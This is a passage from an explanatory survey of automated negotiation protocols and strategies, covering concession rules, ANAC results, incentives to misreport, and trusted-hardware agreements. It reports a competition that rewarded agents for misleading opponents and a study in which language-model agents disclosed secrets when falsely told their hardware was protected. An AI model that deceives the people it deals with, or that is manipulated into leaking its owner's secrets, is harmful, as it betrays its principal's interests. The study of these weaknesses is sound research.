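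Kraus's main example concerns information servers that must agree where to store new data. She has in mind NASA's network of data centres for earth observation, where each centre specialised in certain topics and took the data that fitted them. That policy did not take account of where the users were, and data that matched no centre's topics could be left with no centre to store it. In her model, each server has its own preferences about which server stores which data.

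Here the servers agree quickly, but the rules don't determine which allocation they agree on. If the servers know each other's preferences, then for any allocation that all of them like at least as much as opting out, there is an equilibrium in which they agree on it in the first period. Kraus therefore adds a step before the talks. Each server suggests an allocation, and the group picks the one that scores best on an agreed measure, such as the sum of their utilities. The first server then proposes that allocation and the rest accept. The servers use rules of thumb to search for good candidates because finding every acceptable allocation would take too much computation. Kraus reports better results than under NASA's fixed policy. But the choice of allocation now depends mostly on the agreed measure, which is in effect a bargaining solution, rather than on the rules for exchanging offers.

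### Conceding according to risk

The monotonic concession protocol is for agents that start far apart, whereas agents in Rubinstein's equilibrium agree on the first offer. *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) credits the protocol to 1994 work by Rosenschein and Zlotkin. Each agent makes a proposal in every round, starting with the one that is best for itself. The talks succeed when one agent's proposal satisfies the other. Otherwise, at least one agent must concede by offering the other more than before, or the talks fail. Agents may not take back concessions, so the talks end after a finite number of rounds.

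The protocol doesn't determine who should concede or by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested an answer in 1930: the agent that is less willing to risk conflict should give way. He measured this willingness as

risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer

Suppose the buyer offers 50 and the seller asks 95. The buyer would gain 50 from its own offer and 5 from the seller's, so its risk is 45/50, or 0.90. The seller would gain 55 from its own offer and 10 from the buyer's, so its risk is 45/55, or 0.82. If the buyer holds out and the talks have a chance *x* of collapsing, its expected gain is at most 50 × (1 − *x*), which is more than the 5 it would get by accepting the seller's offer as long as *x* is below 0.90. The seller can tolerate a chance of only 0.82, so it has to concede.

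Under Zeuthen's rule, the seller concedes just enough to make the buyer less willing than the seller to risk conflict. At a price of 90, both agents' risk values would be 0.80, so the seller must go slightly lower, which means asking 89 if prices are whole numbers. The table shows the first rounds and the last. Each product column gives the buyer's gain times the seller's gain at that price.

| Buyer offers | Seller asks | Buyer's risk | Seller's risk | Product at buyer's offer | Product at seller's price | Next to concede |
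|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 500 | 275 | Seller, to 89 |
| 50 | 89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 500 | 539 | Buyer, to 52 |
| 52 | 89 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 576 | 539 | Seller, to 87 |
| 52 | 87 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 576 | 611 | Buyer, to 54 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 70 | 71 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 900 | 899 | Seller, to 70 |

In every row, the agent whose price has the smaller product concedes. This follows from the definition of risk. The buyer's risk is 1 minus the ratio of its gain at the seller's price to its gain at its own price. The seller's risk is 1 minus the ratio of its gain at the buyer's price to its gain at its own price. Multiplying out the denominators turns the comparison of these ratios into a comparison of the two products. Each concession must have a larger product than the other agent's current offer, so the products rise until they can rise no further. The largest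 possible product is 30 × 30 = 900, at a price of 70, which is the Nash solution. John Harsanyi pointed out this link between Zeuthen and Nash in 1956.

To follow the rule, each agent has to calculate the other's risk as well as its own. The buyer needs to know the seller's cost, the seller needs to know what the good is worth to the buyer, and each needs to know what the other would get without a deal. They don't need a common scale of utility, because each agent's risk is a ratio of its own gains, which stays the same if all those gains are doubled.

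Two agents that know all this could calculate 70 directly and skip the 21 concessions. Zeuthen's rule is therefore more useful as an explanation of how haggling could lead to the Nash solution than as a procedure for strangers. Each stranger would have to rely on the other's stated cost or value, and the other would have a reason to lie about it.

### Conceding by the clock

An agent that knows only its own preferences can still follow a timetable. Suppose the seller starts at 110 and is prepared to go down to its cost of 40 by the deadline. If *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, it could ask

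110 − 70 × *t*^*k*

With *k* = 1 the price falls steadily, while with *k* = 5 it is still about 108 halfway through and drops steeply near the end. Researchers call the second kind of timetable "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it.

The buyer starts at 30 and rises to 100 in the same way. If both agents use *k* = 1, they meet at 70 after 57% of the allotted time. If the seller alone switches to *k* = 5, they meet at about 86 after 80% of the time. If both use *k* = 5, they meet at 70 again, but only after 89% of the time. Each agent gains by conceding more slowly than the other, but when both do so they reach the same price later. If delay makes a deal worth less to them, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

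An agent can do better than a fixed timetable if it has some idea of what the other side will accept. Suppose the seller would gain 50 from a sale at 90 and 30 from a sale at 70. It has time for two more offers and believes there is a 30% chance that the buyer would pay 90 and an 80% chance that it would pay 70. Asking 90 first, then 70 if the buyer refuses, gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 30, where 0.5 is the chance that the buyer would pay 70 but not 90. Asking 70 at once gives 0.8 × 30 = 24. Much of the research on negotiation strategies is about estimating such chances from the opponent's earlier offers.

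Researchers test these strategies against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run since 2010. Simple timetables still do fairly well there. In a May 2026 practice tournament with five entrants and 700 negotiations, reported in SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), a Boulware agent came first with an average score of 5,075, followed by an agent named DefaultAgent with 4,862 and a steady conceder (*k* = 1) with 4,839.

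The averages don't show how much the agents differed in risk. The Boulware agent scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in at least another quarter. DefaultAgent never scored below 446, and half of its scores lay between 2,600 and 7,097. The ranking also differed between tournaments. On the March leaderboard, which covers 448 negotiations according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)*, DefaultAgent led with 5,155 and the Boulware agent had 4,686. Both tournaments took place before the final and had few entrants, so they support only the modest conclusion that holding out can match more careful play on average, but with many negotiations that yield nothing.

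### A new offer for a new offer

An opponent that recognises a timetable can repeat its opening offer and wait for the concessions. Dave de Jonge's *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark* (2022) proposes MiCRO, a strategy that concedes only in return for concessions. MiCRO ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and offers the best first. It offers the next outcome on its list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. Otherwise, it repeats one of its old offers. It accepts anything at least as good as the worst offer it has made or is about to make.

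Two agents are negotiating over five possible outcomes, *a* to *e*. Agent 1 likes *a* best and *e* least, agent 2 has the opposite ranking, and both prefer any of the five to no deal. If both play MiCRO, the talks go as follows.

| Turn | Agent | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Offers *a* | Its best outcome |
| 2 | 2 | Offers *e* | Its best outcome |
| 3 | 1 | Offers *b* | Agent 2 has made as many offers as agent 1 |
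| 4 | 2 | Offers *d* | Agent 1 has made a second offer |
| 5 | 1 | Offers *c* | Agent 2 has made a second offer |
| 6 | 2 | Accepts *c* | It was about to offer *c* itself |

Now suppose agent 2 tries to stall by repeating *e* on turn 4. Agent 1 has made two different offers and received only one, so it repeats *a* or *b* instead of making a new offer. Agent 2 can then accept *b*, which it likes less than *c*, or start conceding. An opponent that makes no concessions can therefore get at most one from agent 1.

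Agents that know each other's rankings would also reach the middle outcome, *c*, if the protocol forbids repeated offers. The subgame perfect equilibrium is then the first outcome to appear on both lists as the agents read down them one rank at a time. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, study this kind of bargaining between agents that can rank outcomes but can't put numbers on them. With full information, the agents can compute equilibrium strategies quickly. In this example, agents using MiCRO reach the same outcome without knowing each other's rankings.

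Any deal between two MiCRO agents is Pareto-efficient. If both preferred some other outcome, it would rank higher on both lists, and both agents would have offered it before the actual deal. As Mohammad explains, the guarantee that they will reach a deal covers only balanced scenarios, in which the two agents need almost the same number of concessions to agree. In those scenarios the strategy also achieves a kind of fairness.

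Otherwise, the agents can miss a deal that would benefit both. In the example with five outcomes, suppose agent 2 would rather have no deal than accept *a*, *b* or *c*. It offers *e* and then *d*, and has nothing left to offer. By then agent 1 has offered *a*, *b* and *c*, and it makes no new offers because it has received only two different ones. Both agents repeat their earlier offers until time runs out, although both would have gained from *d*.

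MiCRO also counts every concession equally, however small it is. Suppose *e* comes in three versions that differ only in the wrapping paper. Agent 2 can then offer the three versions one after another while agent 1 gives up *a*, *b* and *c*, and they agree on *d* instead of *c*. An agent that can influence the list of possible outcomes could use this to make its concessions look bigger than they are. Whoever runs the marketplace should therefore draw up the list, or at least merge outcomes that nobody would tell apart.

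De Jonge's MiCRO strategy neither learns nor models its opponent, yet it outperformed the strongest entrants of the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions. In *MiCRO Agent 2022*, De Jonge (2022) claims to have proved that it is optimal in certain types of scenario, under mild assumptions about the opponent. MiCRO is hard to exploit, but he says its main drawback is that it can't exploit weaker opponents either, because it never gets more than one step ahead or behind. This inability loses it points in a tournament but is closer to an advantage in a marketplace, since two agents that can't exploit each other waste less effort trying.

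The victories may reflect easy tests as much as a strong strategy. De Jonge himself traces them to features of the competition's scenarios and concludes that researchers need more challenging ones. The later *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extends the strategy to three or more negotiators and repeats the suspicion that the usual benchmarks are too simple.

### Changing the protocol instead of the strategy

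Mohammad thinks researchers have put their effort in the wrong place. They have produced hundreds of strategies for alternating offers and its variants but have rarely asked whether a different protocol would work better. He acknowledges that the protocol is attractive because it resembles human haggling, anyone can tell from the last move whether there is a deal, and a new strategy can be compared with many existing ones. But he knows of almost no strategy for it that always finds a deal when one exists, makes that deal efficient and fair, and is also in equilibrium, though MiCRO comes close in balanced scenarios.

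Mohammad blames two features of the protocol. The first is that agents can gain by stalling. He cites a repeat rate of over 75%, which is good evidence of wasted messages but weaker evidence of stalling, because MiCRO also repeats offers while it waits for its opponent to move. The second is that an offer becomes the agreement as soon as the other side accepts it. Agents therefore hesitate to make offers just to see how the other side reacts, and they may never find the outcomes that suit both. Some researchers let the proposer withdraw after an acceptance, which Mohammad thinks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

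His model for a better approach is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding honestly is then what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a dominant strategy, meaning that an agent can't do better whatever the others do. The payment rule gives bidders no reason to outguess each other. Alternating offers have no dominant strategy. In the price example, the seller does best to hold out if the buyer is about to give in, and to settle if it isn't.

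To search for alternatives, Mohammad (2024), in *Generalized Bargaining Protocols*, defined a whole family of protocols that need no mediator. All offers come from the agents, and any agent can walk away at any time, so nobody ends up with less than its disagreement payoff unless it makes a mistake. Each agent's offers run in a separate thread, to which the other agents respond. One set of rules determines who may make offers, to whom and when. Three more rules do most of the work:

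- The filtering rule removes offers that an agent may no longer make.
- The update rule keeps a record of tentative agreements in each thread.
- The evaluation rule checks those records and decides whether the agents have a deal.

Alternating offers is one protocol in this family. Agents may offer any outcome, and a single acceptance ends the talks. Mohammad's alternative, Tentative Agreements Unique Offers (TAU), changes all three rules. Once an agent repeats an offer, it must keep repeating that offer for the rest of the talks. The agents reach a deal only when every agent has offered and accepted the same outcome.

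For TAU he proposes a strategy called Wasting Accepting Rational (WAR). A WAR agent first offers every outcome that is worse for it than no deal, in random order. It then offers the remaining outcomes from best to worst, and repeats the last one when it has none left. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as no deal.

The opening offers are safe, because the agent would refuse the same outcomes if its partner proposed them. They also keep the negotiation going. In the earlier case where MiCRO got stuck because agent 2 finds only *e* and *d* acceptable, agent 2 now spends three rounds offering *a*, *b* and *c*, while agent 1 offers the same three in earnest. In the fourth round, agent 1 offers *d* and agent 2 offers *e*. In the fifth, whichever agent moves first matches its partner's last offer, so the deal is *e* if agent 1 moves first and *d* if agent 2 does. Both agents prefer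 either deal to none.

The fewer outcomes an agent can accept, the later it starts to concede. Suppose agent 2 can also accept *c*. MiCRO would lead to *c*, agent 2's worst acceptable outcome. Under TAU, two WAR agents would agree on *d*, and each has exactly one acceptable outcome that it likes less than *d*. Their agreement follows a version of the egalitarian rule that counts ranks instead of comparing utilities.

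Mohammad claims that two WAR agents form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to agents with private information. Each agent acts on its beliefs about the others and revises those beliefs as it observes their actions. He also claims that the outcome is efficient and fair in terms of ranks, and that the agents always find a deal if one exists. These claims cover two agents with a finite list of outcomes, excluding cases where one agent is indifferent between the final agreement and some other outcome but its partner isn't. He also reports that, in practice, TAU with WAR is fairer and faster than the best strategies for alternating offers.

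He sketches the equilibrium without giving the proof, and his rules leave one deviation unexplained. Suppose both agents can accept all five outcomes, and agent 1 offers *a* and then keeps repeating it, which TAU allows. Agent 2 plays WAR, so it accepts *a* and works down its own list through *e*, *d*, *c* and *b* until it offers *a* itself. Agent 1 then gets its favourite outcome instead of *c*. If *a* is unacceptable to agent 2, however, there is no deal, so whether agent 1 gains by deviating depends on how accurately it judges agent 2. An agent that thinks its partner is keen to trade would be tempted. The full proof must rule this out with an assumption about agents' beliefs or a further rule.

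MiCRO handles the same deviation easily because it stops conceding when its partner does, but this also means it can miss a deal that both sides want. WAR finds that deal because it keeps conceding whatever its partner does. An agent that doesn't know its partner's preferences can't tell whether the partner is refusing to concede or has nothing left to concede, so any strategy risks either conceding too much to the first kind of partner or losing a deal with the second. WAR seems the better choice when losing a deal is much worse than getting a bad price, while MiCRO looks safer against strangers who have studied the agent's strategy.

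TAU may also require many messages. A contract with five terms and ten options for each has 100,000 possible outcomes. If half of them are unacceptable to an agent following WAR, it makes 50,000 throwaway offers before its first serious one. Conventional programs can do this quickly, but it would be impractical for a language-model agent that has to compose each message.

Mohammad concedes that WAR agents give up privacy. An agent's acceptances show its partner exactly which outcomes it would accept, and its later offers show how it ranks them. Agents in the current competition are learning to hide their preferences instead, since the 2026 edition of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewarded each agent both for the deal it made and for how well it misled its opponent.

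## Private information and the incentive to misreport

Agents have a reason to hide their preferences even outside competitions that award points for doing so. A buyer that knows the lowest price a seller would take has no reason to offer more.

### Why agents shade their bids

Under the rule that sets the price halfway between the two reported limits, an agent that exaggerates a lot can lose the sale. But an agent with an honest partner gains by exaggerating slightly. It gets a better price in every sale that still goes through, and it loses only the sales in which the two limits were almost equal, which would have earned it almost nothing.

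To work out how much, suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each agent knows its own number but only the range of the other's. The seller submits a sealed ask *s* and the buyer a sealed bid *b*. If *b* is at least *s*, they trade at the midpoint. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described an equilibrium in which both agents follow linear rules:

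*s* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

*b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

Under the buyer's rule, bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/12 to 3/4. If the seller raises its ask *s* slightly, the price rises by half the increase whenever the bid still meets the ask, which covers a range of bids of length 3/4 − *s*. But if the bid falls between the old ask and the new one, the seller loses a sale worth *s* − *c* to it. At the best ask, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so (3/4 − *s*)/2 = *s* − *c*, which gives the seller's rule. The buyer faces asks from 1/4 to 11/12. By the same argument, its best bid satisfies (*b* − 1/4)/2 = *v* − *b*, which gives the buyer's rule.

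Under these two rules, the bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Suppose the price example works the same way, with costs and values from 0 to 120. The seller with a cost of 40 asks 56.67, the buyer with a value of 100 bids 76.67, and they trade at 66.67. A buyer with a value of 65 would bid only 53.33, so they would not trade, even though any price between 40 and 65 would have benefited both.

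On the scale from 0 to 1, a sale is worthwhile half the time but takes place only 9/32 of the time, or 28%, so the agents miss 44% of the worthwhile sales. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so the agents lose a smaller share of the possible gain. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* for positive *d*, so the average joint gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. If every worthwhile sale took place, it would be 1/6. The agents therefore capture 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%.

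This is one of the better equilibria. In a worse one, every seller asks 1 and every buyer bids 0, so nobody trades, and no agent can gain by changing only its own offer.

### Why no other rule does better

The revelation principle lets a designer look for a protocol that recovers the missing 16% without testing every candidate. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) explains the principle for automated agents. If agents reach an outcome in equilibrium under some protocol, a designer can also reach it with a direct protocol, which asks each agent for its private information and gives it no reason to lie.

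The proof of the revelation principle constructs a protocol that takes the agents' reports and plays their old equilibrium strategies for them. In the sealed-bid case, the seller reports *c* and the protocol submits 2*c*/3 + 1/4 on its behalf. Reporting a false cost would have the same effect as bidding like a seller with that cost, which the seller could already do under the original protocol and would not gain from. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but the outcome is no more efficient than before, because the protocol now does the shading that the agents used to do. The principle is useful mainly for proving limits, because if no honest direct protocol can achieve an outcome, no protocol can.

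Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved such a limit. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer negotiate over one indivisible good.
- Each agent's cost or value is private and independent of the other's. Both agents know the distributions, which have no gaps.
- The two ranges overlap, so that sometimes there should be a sale and sometimes not.
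- The agents are neutral towards risk, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the good.
- Each agent can stay out after learning its own cost or value.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside money.

Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller.

The uniform case shows why. Suppose a direct protocol achieved every worthwhile sale, and let *U*(*v*) be the expected gain of a buyer with value *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *e*, could report *v* instead. It would get the good as often as a buyer with value *v* and pay the same, but value the good *e* more. To keep this buyer honest, *U* must rise with *v* at a rate equal to the chance of getting the good. That chance is *v*, because the seller's cost is below *v* with probability *v*.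 The buyer with the lowest value can't expect a loss, or it would stay out, so a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together therefore need at least 1/3 per negotiation on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so outsiders would have to supply the rest.

Giving up some sales reduces this bill. If the agents trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *k*, each of them needs an average of (1 − *k*)³/6 to stay honest, while trade creates (1 − *k*)²(1 + 2*k*)/6. The gain covers both amounts once *k* reaches 1/4, the same gap as in the sealed-bid auction. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how to compute the best possible rule for a wide class of cases, and in the uniform case that rule is to trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Lecture notes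 on the theorem from Ohio State University conclude that a bargaining game is optimal if its equilibrium produces as much gain as the best rule. The sealed-bid auction is therefore as good as any protocol can be here, provided the agents play the linear equilibrium.

The theorem also applies to longer negotiations. A seller can hold out to show that its cost is high, and a sale may eventually follow, but the delay uses up part of the gain from trade.

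Relaxing the assumptions helps more. If everyone knows that costs lie below 50 and values above 50, a fixed price of 50 always produces a sale without anyone reporting anything. Gresik and Satterthwaite show in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that adding traders also reduces the loss, because each agent has less influence over the price. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia question the assumption about money and risk. They find that two privately informed agents can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if wealth has a large enough effect on how much they want the good. An agent that makes thousands of small purchases for a large company probably fits neither description, so the original theorem seems the better guide for automated procurement.

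### Lies about tasks

Honesty is easier to achieve when agents share work. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's main example, two postmen start at the post office, each with letters to deliver, and can exchange letters before they set off. Each wants to travel as little as possible, however many letters he carries. Both know the map, but neither knows which letters the other was given.

The postmen declare their letters, and the protocol divides the declared letters so as to maximise the product of their gains, as Nash's solution requires. A postman's gain is the length of the trip it would have made alone minus the length of the trip it has to make under the deal. Some outside authority enforces the deal. A postman can lie in three ways:

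- **Hiding:** it keeps quiet about a letter and delivers it privately.
- **Phantom:** it claims a letter that doesn't exist and that it couldn't produce.
- **Decoy:** it claims a letter that doesn't exist but that it could write on the spot if someone asked to see it.

Suppose both postmen have letters for a near address, 1 mile away, and a far address, 2 miles away in another direction. Working alone, each would travel 6 miles. If both are honest, one is chosen at random to go to the near address (2 miles round trip) and the other goes to the far one (4 miles). The first saves 4 miles and the second saves 2, so each postman's expected saving is 3 miles.

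If postman 1 hides its letter to the near address, it appears to need to travel only 4 miles. Sending the postman to the far address would appear to save it nothing, so the protocol sends it to the near one. The postman delivers the hidden letter while it is there and gains 4 for certain.

Postman 1 can do just as well by inventing a letter, known as a phantom. It claims the letter is for a house 3 miles beyond the near address, which brings its apparent trip to 12 miles. Its partner would never agree to go that far, so postman 1 again gets the near side. It turns back after 1 mile with a gain of 4, and its partner can't check whether it reached the house.

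Both lies exploit the small number of ways to divide whole letters between two people. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore let the agents agree on lotteries. In an all-or-nothing deal, the postmen draw lots and one of them delivers everything, with the odds set so that both expect the same gain. Honest postmen in the example have an even chance of a 6-mile trip and still expect to gain 3. But lying now backfires:

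- If postman 1 hides its near letter, it has a 1/3 chance of delivering everything. In the other 2/3 of cases it still has to walk 2 miles with the hidden letter. It expects to travel 3.33 miles, so its gain falls to 2.67.
- If it invents the phantom, its apparent workload raises its chance of delivering everything to 3/4. It expects to travel 4.5 miles, so its gain falls to 1.5. In the remaining quarter of cases it must hand over a letter that doesn't exist.

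Decoys can work even under this rule if the roads form loops. In another example, postman 1's letters need a 6-mile trip, postman 2's need 4 miles, and a single 7-mile loop covers them all. If both are honest, they save 3 miles in total and each expects to save 1.5. If postman 1 falsely claims to have a letter for a house on a shortcut it would take home when working alone, its own trip still appears to be 6 miles, but delivering everything appears to take 9. The apparent saving falls to 1 mile, and the protocol adjusts the odds of who delivers everything so that each postman expects half of that. But when postman 1 has to deliver everything, it skips the decoy and travels only 7 miles, so its real expected saving is 1.72 miles. Postman 2 expects to save only 0.5, partly because it makes a pointless detour whenever it does the job.

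Postman 1 can find such a lie without knowing its partner's letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under all-or-nothing deals, an agent that knows only that its own tasks cost more than its partner's can construct a decoy that may help it and never hurts it.

Whether honesty is stable depends on how the costs of tasks combine. The results below concern two agents in domains where doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call subadditive. Such a domain is concave if adding tasks to a set never costs more than adding them to a smaller set within it. It is modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. The table lists the lies that can benefit the agent telling them.

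| Domain | Example | Fixed division of tasks | All-or-nothing lottery | Any lottery over divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Sending faxes, with a fee per number called | Hiding | None | Hiding |
| Concave | Database queries, or letters on roads without loops | All three | None | Hiding |
| Subadditive only | Letters on roads with loops | All three | Decoys | Hiding and decoys |

In the last row, inventing phantom tasks under lotteries fails only if the penalty for discovered lies is heavy enough. Allowing a wider range of lotteries also makes honesty less stable, because some of them send the liar past its hidden task anyway, so that doing the task takes no extra work. In one modular example, hiding a letter raises a postman's gain from 4 to 4.5 under such a lottery but lowers it to 3.83 under an all-or-nothing deal.

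These results don't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. In a subadditive domain, having one agent do everything is always efficient, whatever the tasks are, so the reports affect only each agent's odds of doing the work. In a sale, the reports also determine whether there should be a deal. This way of securing honesty leaves one agent with all the work, which is a problem if an agent can't handle the whole load or dislikes gambling. The costs must also be public. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast this with two cars at an intersection, whose lanes show where each is heading but not how much its passengers care about getting there quickly.

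### Paying for honest reports

Bidders in a second-price auction have no reason to lie about their values. If three buyers value the good at 100, 80 and 60 and bid honestly, the first wins and pays the second-highest bid, 80. Bidding 85 wouldn't lower that price, and bidding 75 would forfeit a gain of 20. A buyer that bids above its value wins additional auctions only when the price exceeds that value. The seller can still gain by misreporting, though. If its cost is 40 and it guesses the top value correctly, it can set a minimum price of 95 and collect 95 instead of 80.

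Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rules extend the idea to many other joint decisions. The protocol picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and sets payments so that each agent's own gain rises and falls with everyone's total, which means no agent can gain by lying. In a single sale, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. If both report honestly in the price example, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 100, and each gains the full 60. Someone else has to supply the missing 60. In the uniform case, the average shortfall is 1/6, the same gap as in the Myerson-Satterthwaite argument.

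The subsidy also lets the buyer and seller profit by lying together, even though neither gains by lying alone. If the buyer claims a value of 1,000 and the seller claims a cost of 0, the buyer pays nothing, the sponsor pays the seller 1,000, and the two agents can split the money afterwards.

An entry fee could replace the sponsor. In the uniform case, charging each agent 1/12 would cover the average shortfall, but a buyer with a value below about 0.41 expects to gain less than the fee and will stay out. Before the agents learn their values, each expects to gain 1/6, which is more than the fee, so both would agree to it. Two developers who expect their agents to meet thousands of times could therefore join the scheme for the whole series, as long as neither can withdraw its agent from negotiations where it expects to gain less than the fee.

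In other settings, the agents have to pay money out. Ephrati and Rosenschein used the Clarke tax, a rule of this family, to let automated agents make group decisions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that the taxes have to leave the system, because returning them to the agents could restore the incentive to lie. The tax gives the agents a reason to report honestly, but they lose whatever they pay.

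A trusted third party can collect the reports and apply the rule, so that neither agent sees the other's limit. This protects an honest agent from its partner, but the theorem still applies, because it covers protocols run by an impartial mediator. The agents have the same reasons to lie to the mediator as to each other. They also have to trust the mediator. In the auction above, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a bid of 99 and charge the winner 19 more. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites work by Akbarpour and Li in which many standard mechanisms become infeasible once the auctioneer can exploit what it knows.

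### Verified disclosure

If agents can prove their private information, the protocol no longer has to reward honesty. For example, if a seller can prove its cost with invoices, the seller with the highest possible cost will show them, because it wants the buyer to know how little it can lower its price. The buyer then infers that a seller who shows no invoices has a lower cost, so the seller with the next-highest cost shows its invoices too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the lowest cost has no reason to show its invoices. Unravelling requires that the proof is inexpensive to provide and that the buyer knows the seller has it. If the buyer thinks the seller may have lost its invoices, the seller can withhold them without revealing much about its cost.

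A buyer's value is harder to prove, because it may depend on unwritten plans. Disclosure can also be risky when the information is itself for sale. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Agents that can inspect each other's programs have other ways to make disclosure conditional, but ordinary agents need some way to show information and then take it back.

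### Hardware that forgets

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running. An inventor's agent shows the invention to an investor's agent, which examines it and bargains over a price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes everything.

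Suppose an invention is worth 40 to the inventor alone and 100 with the investor's help. Without protection, the investor could take whatever it sees, so the inventor shows nothing and keeps its 40. If each side's AI agent negotiates inside secure hardware, theft is impossible. The agents apply Nash's solution and set a price of 70, so each side gains 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the agents serve their owners perfectly and the hardware is secure enough for the value at stake.

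They also estimate how much is safe to disclose. The secret can be split among several hardware providers so that thieves need *k* of them to collude. If each colluder has an independent chance *p* of giving the plot away and each then pays a penalty *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a *p* of 20%, the limit is about 2.9 times the penalty for three colluders and 10.3 times for five. If the invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor discloses only a part worth that much. The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, which is hard to make for a flaw nobody has found yet. Schlegel and Sun list several kinds of attack that researchers have already demonstrated, including ones that infer secrets from the timing of memory operations.

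Stephenson and colleagues allow for some mistakes by the agents. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one of their examples, the investor's expected payoff stays positive until errors reach 0.6 with a budget cap and 0.4 without one, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1. These errors are random, but if an opponent could talk an agent into overpaying, the errors would consistently favor the opponent. The cap would then limit each loss but not prevent repeated losses.

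Cryptography offers alternatives that don't rely on a chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inventor can prove a claim about the invention without revealing anything else. But the investor has to know which claims to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, thinks it is a forklift, and gets an elephant. Even the claim can reveal too much, since proof that a problem has a solution can save a rival years of work. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without any one of them holding all the data. Stephenson and colleagues treat this method as a supplement to the hardware, because the parties might still collude.

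Schlegel and Sun study forgetting more generally, as a commitment an agent can make before it learns something. The other side must be able to see that the agent has made this commitment, because a program could keep a hidden copy of what it claims to have deleted. They suggest uses beyond the sale of ideas. An auctioneer that forgets the losing bids can't exploit them in the next sale, and a negotiator that forgets earlier offers can't use them to build a reputation for never giving in.

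The hardware solves only the theft part of the private information problem. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the invention's value is the only secret, and the investor's agent can learn it by inspecting the invention. If the investor also has private plans that affect what the invention is worth to it, its agent can still understate that worth, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem arises again inside the protected area. To remove it, both sides would have to submit records that the other's agent can verify, such as invoices or sales forecasts.

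Language-model agents add a practical difficulty because they can't tell for themselves where they are running. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to play an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions. They varied what each model learned about its surroundings. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

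| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in protected hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in protected hardware, with no proof | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| The same claim, and the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim that the hardware was protected accounted for most of the increase in disclosure, so a thief could benefit by lying about the hardware. A successful check added little on average, but individual models reacted very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. The tests did not use real protected hardware, and a model might withhold information for reasons unrelated to security, so the scores are an imperfect measure of what the models believed. Even with a successful check, average disclosure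 was less than half the theoretical recommendation.

Bottazzi and Park had earlier given language models a similar guarantee of secrecy in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. For the sale of an invention, the simplest remedy may be not to let the model decide whether to disclose. Ordinary software can verify the attestation and load the invention file only if the check passes, and the owner can instruct the agent to disclose freely once it has the file.

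## Threats and stubborn demands

An agent can get a better price by threatening to make a failed negotiation worse for its partner, or by binding itself to a high demand so that the partner must choose between a poor deal and none. Both tactics can work even when the agents know each other's costs and values.

### Making failure worse

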